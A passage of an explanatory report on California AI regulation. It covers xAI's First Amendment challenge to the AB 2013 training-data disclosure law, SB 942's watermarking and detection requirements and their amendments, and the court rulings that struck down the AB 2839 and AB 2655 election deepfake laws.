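The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Under the Ninth Circuit's precedents, which bind federal courts in California, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that makes a company speak directly to the public, unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought these disclosures probably were commercial, because they help people decide which AI model to use. He therefore applied the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which asks whether a law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He didn't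 rely on the more lenient test for plain factual disclosures because the Supreme Court has mostly confined it to misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from training-data information. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but an injunction required a likelihood of success.

To show how a consumer might benefit, Bernal imagined someone who wanted to know whether a model had been trained on certain medical or scientific data. That person couldn't find out from OpenAI's page. This is a problem for California, whose two main defenses conflict. Demanding less detail weakens the trade-secret claim but also makes it harder to show that the law helps consumers. Bernal left room for this argument, writing that further litigation might demonstrate the "limited utility" of high-level summaries.

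He considered the vagueness claim premature. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and an incomplete list of topics gives a developer more guidance than no list. He declined to decide how the law applies to a developer that licenses or adapts someone else's system, because xAI was challenging it only as it applied to xAI. How it applies to the tenancy-letter firm therefore remains unclear.

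xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. In September it added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. Bonta answered that information to help consumers choose a model was "classic commercial speech", in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). He had support from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, which might have been expected to distrust compelled speech. In a brief described on the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page, it argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

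The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal ends, and AB 2013 remains in force.

The outcome may matter more for other laws than for AB 2013. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts say an appeals ruling could endanger disclosure laws across the country, including ones not yet written. SB 53 would presumably be among them, since it also works mainly by making developers publish information. California could cite a different public interest in defending SB 53, preventing catastrophes. But if the Ninth Circuit held that statements about how a company builds its models are not commercial speech,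 SB 53's safety-plan requirement would probably face strict scrutiny.

### What SB 942 requires

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, is more demanding than AB 2013 because it requires developers to build marking and detection into their products, whereas they can comply with AB 2013 by writing a web page.

SB 942 also covers fewer companies than AB 2013. The law firm Cooley (2024) noted that, of the two, only SB 942 has a numerical threshold. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. The definition in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* does not require those users to be Californians. Because the threshold is based on users rather than a model's size or cost, SB 942 could apply to a popular image app built on a cheap model but not to a more expensive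 model with few users.

TechInformed described the duties as they stood when the law took effect. A provider must put a latent disclosure, meaning a hidden mark, in every image, video or audio clip its system creates. Where feasible, the mark must record the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Where technically feasible, it must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The provider must also offer users a manifest disclosure, a visible label that the content is AI-generated, but users decide whether to include it. The hidden mark matters more because somebody who wants to deceive people will leave out the visible label.

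These requirements do not cover text, even though the definition of a covered system includes systems that generate it. A fake news report about a flooded polling station, for example, would not need the mark required on a fake photograph of it. The law also exempts products that offer only non-user-generated games, television, films or interactive experiences.

The provider must also offer a free tool that lets anyone check a file or web address for its marks. The tool only has to recognize content from that provider's system, so a reporter who receives a suspicious video would have to try one company's tool after another. A match would be good evidence that AI had made or altered the video, but the lack of a match would prove little, because the video might come from a system below the threshold or someone might have removed the mark. The industry coalition behind the C2PA provenance standard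 acknowledges that people can remove ordinary metadata from a file. Its more durable method adds an invisible watermark or a fingerprint that software can use to recover the lost record.

A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden mark. If it learns that a licensee has disabled the mark, it has 96 hours to revoke the license. Revocation is workable when the licensee reaches the model through the company's own servers, but much less useful once the company has published the model's weights, because it can't retrieve the copies.

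Unlike AB 2013, SB 942 sets its own penalties. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which would hurt a startup but not a company the size of Google.

### The delay and the expansion

The law was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in October 2025 Newsom signed AB 853, which delayed it to 2 August 2026, so no daily penalties could accrue before then. The new date coincided with the start of similar rules in the European Union. Senator Josh Becker, the law's co-author, called this coordination unprecedented, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*.

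AB 853 postponed SB 942 but extended it to companies that the original law had left out. From 2027, large online platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, according to the official digest in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. Sites that host generative AI systems also have duties from that year. For models first produced for sale in California from 2028 onward, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users include a hidden mark in what they record.

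Until the platform duty begins, SB 942 mainly helps people who already suspect a file is fake and check it. Most people who see a fake video in their feed don't do either, so the platform duty fills a large gap.

Becker has since proposed rewriting the law again. SB 1000, whose findings state that "AI provenance technology is still developing", would replace the detection tool with a revised verification tool, let providers use compliant tools from other companies, and drop the visible label. It would also cut the deadline for ending a license to 72 hours and remove the one-million-user threshold. Removing the threshold would extend SB 942 to small developers, which AB 2013 already covers. On 10 August 2026, eight days after SB 942 took effect, SB 1000 was awaiting a vote in the Assembly, where it needed a two-thirds majority.

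## What happened to the election deepfake laws

The three election bills that Newsom signed on stage at Dreamforce are a good test of his preference for laws on "specific, known risks", because faked campaign material already existed and each bill dealt with one use of AI. Within a year, a federal judge had ruled against two of them.

### The Harris video

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, a right-wing commentator who posts as "Mr Reagan", made a fake campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The voice calls Harris a "diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet", according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). It also says she is the candidate "because Joe Biden finally exposed his senility at the debate", a line quoted in MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Kohls titled the video "Kamala Harris Ad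 PARODY". Elon Musk, whose company X Corp. runs the platform X, reposted it there.

Newsom wrote that the video "should be illegal", and on 17 September he announced that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California". An Assembly committee was already analyzing AB 2655 in April, before Harris was running for president, so the Legislature had not written the bills in response to Kohls. But by tying them to a video with "parody" in its title, Newsom gave their opponents an example of protected speech that the state wanted to suppress.

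### How each law works

In the 120 days before a vote, AB 2839 bars people from knowingly distributing election material that contains certain "materially deceptive" audio or visual media. Media is materially deceptive if someone intentionally created or altered it digitally so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. The ban applies if the media shows a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and is reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covers fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that are likely to undermine confidence in the result.

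Anyone who receives the material can sue for damages and a court order, even if the defendant only republished it. Satire and parody are legal only if they are labeled as manipulated.

Once a Californian reports a post, AB 2655 gives a large platform 36 hours to reply and 72 hours to remove or label the post if it meets the law's definition. The removal duty runs from 120 days before an election through election day, and for some content it lasts another 60 days. The labeling duty begins six months before the election. Platforms must also take down copies of anything they have already removed under the law. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors can ask a court to order compliance, but they can't collect damages. The law exempts satire and parody without requiring a label, but it doesn't define either term.

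AB 2355 requires political committees to disclose AI content in their advertisements but does not ban it. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission enforces the law through court orders and its existing powers under campaign law, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024).

Under AB 2839, Kohls would have had to label his video or risk a lawsuit from any viewer. Under AB 2655, X would have had three days after a complaint to decide whether the video was satire. AB 2355 would presumably not have applied, because Kohls was a commentator, not a political committee.

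### The lawsuit

Kohls sued Attorney General Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber on the day Newsom signed the bills. He challenged AB 2839 and AB 2655 (Pollard, 2025, *Kohls v. Bonta*). Judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction against AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, fifteen days after the law took effect and about five weeks before the election. He left in effect only a rule about disclosures in audio-only material.

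The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor, filed a separate suit. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble sued in November, and Mendez combined the cases. California agreed that month to postpone enforcement of AB 2655, and later extended the agreement to October 2025. Mendez heard arguments on both laws on 5 August 2025. He ruled against AB 2655 that day and against AB 2839 on 29 August.

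### Why AB 2839 failed

The parties agreed that AB 2839 had to survive at least strict scrutiny, because it restricted political speech according to its content.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that political deepfakes pose a risk to elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. Legislators had cited robocalls, allegedly in Joe Biden's voice, that urged voters to stay home from the 2024 New Hampshire primary. The state's expert also gave evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters and reduce their trust in election results.

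But California also had to use the least restrictive means available, and it lost on that point. Mendez thought that existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright gave people some recourse against fakes. He also suggested that the state could have narrowed AB 2839 by banning only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or only speech that actually interferes with voters, or by letting only the candidates harmed by a fake sue over it. Such a law might well have covered the New Hampshire robocalls, which were among California's best evidence, but it would not have covered the Harris video.

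California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez replied that those laws generally require actual harm, while AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely and let almost anyone sue. He also objected that the law favored one viewpoint, because it banned fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that made the candidate look good.

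The state's strongest practical argument was that corrections come too late. Its expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for the government to counter them. Mendez preferred the challengers' evidence that online platforms were already adopting fact-checking tools that could work at scale, such as X's Community Notes. That evidence does not prove that voters see a correction before they vote, but under strict scrutiny California had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that it had not.

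### Why a label burdens parody

California argued that AB 2839 didn't threaten satirists because obvious humor would not pass for an authentic record, and satire that might fool someone needed only a label. But in defending the law in 2024, the state had argued that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real, which weakened the first point. Mendez found that people had mistaken some of the challengers' work for authentic footage.

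He objected to the label's size because AB 2839's formatting rules would have made it fill the whole screen in many videos, leaving little room for the joke. He also wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", an objection that would apply to a smaller label too. A parody works by imitating its target, and a notice that explains the imitation changes what the satirist has chosen to say.

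California asked Mendez to treat the label requirement like the disclosures that campaign finance law requires, which courts usually review less strictly, or to strike down only the size rule. He refused both requests. He considered satire a creative form unlike campaign finance reporting, and he thought that if only the label rule survived, it would bind humorists while leaving fakes meant to deceive unlabeled.

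By March 2026 the Harris video, still on YouTube, carried labels marking it as parody and as "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost. This is some evidence that a modest label doesn't ruin a parody, but it does little to help California's legal case, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not YouTube.

Mendez also held that AB 2839 was too vague. He gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might win over some voters and repel others, so its maker couldn't know whether it was likely to "harm" the candidate's prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, although Newsom had told the public he was making it illegal.

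The final injunction stops Bonta and Weber from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, but not against anyone else. In theory, a voter could still sue someone else under the law, and that defendant could cite Mendez's opinion.

### Why AB 2655 failed

Mendez decided the AB 2655 case under Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. He did not reach the First Amendment. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, Section 230 bars a state-law claim against an online service if the claim treats the service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. California disputed only whether AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers.

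Mendez found that the law violated Section 230, according to X Corp.'s brief. He reasoned that deciding whether to take down a user's post is a publisher's job, and that adding a label resembles editing. The reporting system existed to support the removal and labeling duties, so it was invalid too. He also found that the law violated a separate part of Section 230 that protects platforms when they give people tools to restrict objectionable material.

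Mendez doubted that platforms could comply with AB 2655. At least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections, and the law's undefined term "elected official" might cover several hundred thousand people nationwide. A platform would have to know what each of them had or had not said. It could also be sued for leaving up a post that it should have removed, but the law provided no remedy for wrongly removing one. Mendez agreed with the challengers that this would encourage platforms to remove too much.

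The Legislature passed AB 2655 even though the state Senate Judiciary Committee had predicted that it would "likely" face a challenge under Section 230.

The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in 2025, protects only X Corp. and Rumble. But California then agreed not to enforce the law against any provider of an "interactive computer service," Section 230's term for platforms like these. That leaves AB 2655 with little or no practical effect unless the state wins its appeal.

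### The appeal

California appealed the AB 2655 ruling to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025 (case No. 25-6138) and asked the court in January 2026 to reinstate the law. The state mainly argues that Section 230 doesn't stop states from requiring platforms to remove certain material, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*.

The state makes three arguments for this, which X Corp.'s brief quotes in order to rebut them.

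- **No discretion.** Publishers choose what to print, but AB 2655 gives a platform no choice about a post that meets the definition. X Corp. answers that Section 230 exists to stop governments from taking that choice away, and that platforms would still have to judge which posts qualify.
- **No monitoring.** AB 2655 requires a platform to act on reports, not to search through everything its users post. X Corp. replies that a duty to remove posts is enough to trigger Section 230, whether or not the platform must look for them.
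- **A duty to obey the law.** A platform that ignored AB 2655 would be liable for breaking a statute, not for a publishing decision. X Corp. points out that the same could be said of any statute, and that the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to statutory claims before.

The monitoring argument seems the best of these, because some Ninth Circuit decisions emphasize the burden of monitoring. Even so, the precedents favor X Corp. In one case its brief cites, the court applied Section 230 because the defendant could avoid liability only by removing users' posts, which is also true under AB 2655.

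Even if California wins on Section 230, the Ninth Circuit might still strike down AB 2655 under the First Amendment. Alliance Defending Freedom asks it to do so in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). Mendez left that question open, but AB 2655 shares much of the wording he found unconstitutional in AB 2839, including the test of likely harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) and the First Amendment Coalition have also sided with the challengers.

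The challengers filed their briefs in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled since. The appeal does not cover the ruling on AB 2839, and it is unclear whether California appealed that ruling separately.

### The law nobody challenged

AB 2355 was not part of *Kohls v. Bonta* and appears to remain in force. It is easier to defend than the other two because it lets committees run any advertisement they like and fits into an established system of campaign disclosure. But Mendez wrote that laws compelling speech for transparency face strict scrutiny even in campaign finance, and a committee could use that reasoning against AB 2355 if other judges agreed.

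### Were narrow laws the sounder choice?

Newsom was right that election deepfakes were a known risk, and Mendez accepted the evidence of that danger. AB 2839 failed for other reasons. The challengers still dispute the danger, arguing on appeal that California never proved that such content had deceived "a single voter".

The laws' narrow focus did not protect them, and it contributed to AB 2839's legal problems. A law that singles out deceptive media about candidates and elections is specific, as Newsom wanted, but it also restricts speech because of its topic, which triggers strict scrutiny. Regulating AI by its use therefore carries a high legal risk when the use is political speech. Laws that make platforms remove users' posts carry a different risk. SB 981, which requires social media platforms to remove confirmed sexual deepfakes, might face the same Section 230 objection as AB 2655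 if a platform challenged it.

These risks have little to do with SB 1047. Its safety duties did not depend on what anyone said about a candidate or make platforms responsible for their users' posts. Developers might have challenged its requirement to publish safety plans as compelled speech, the argument xAI made against AB 2013. No court considered the bill, so the rulings against the deepfake laws are not evidence of how it would have fared.
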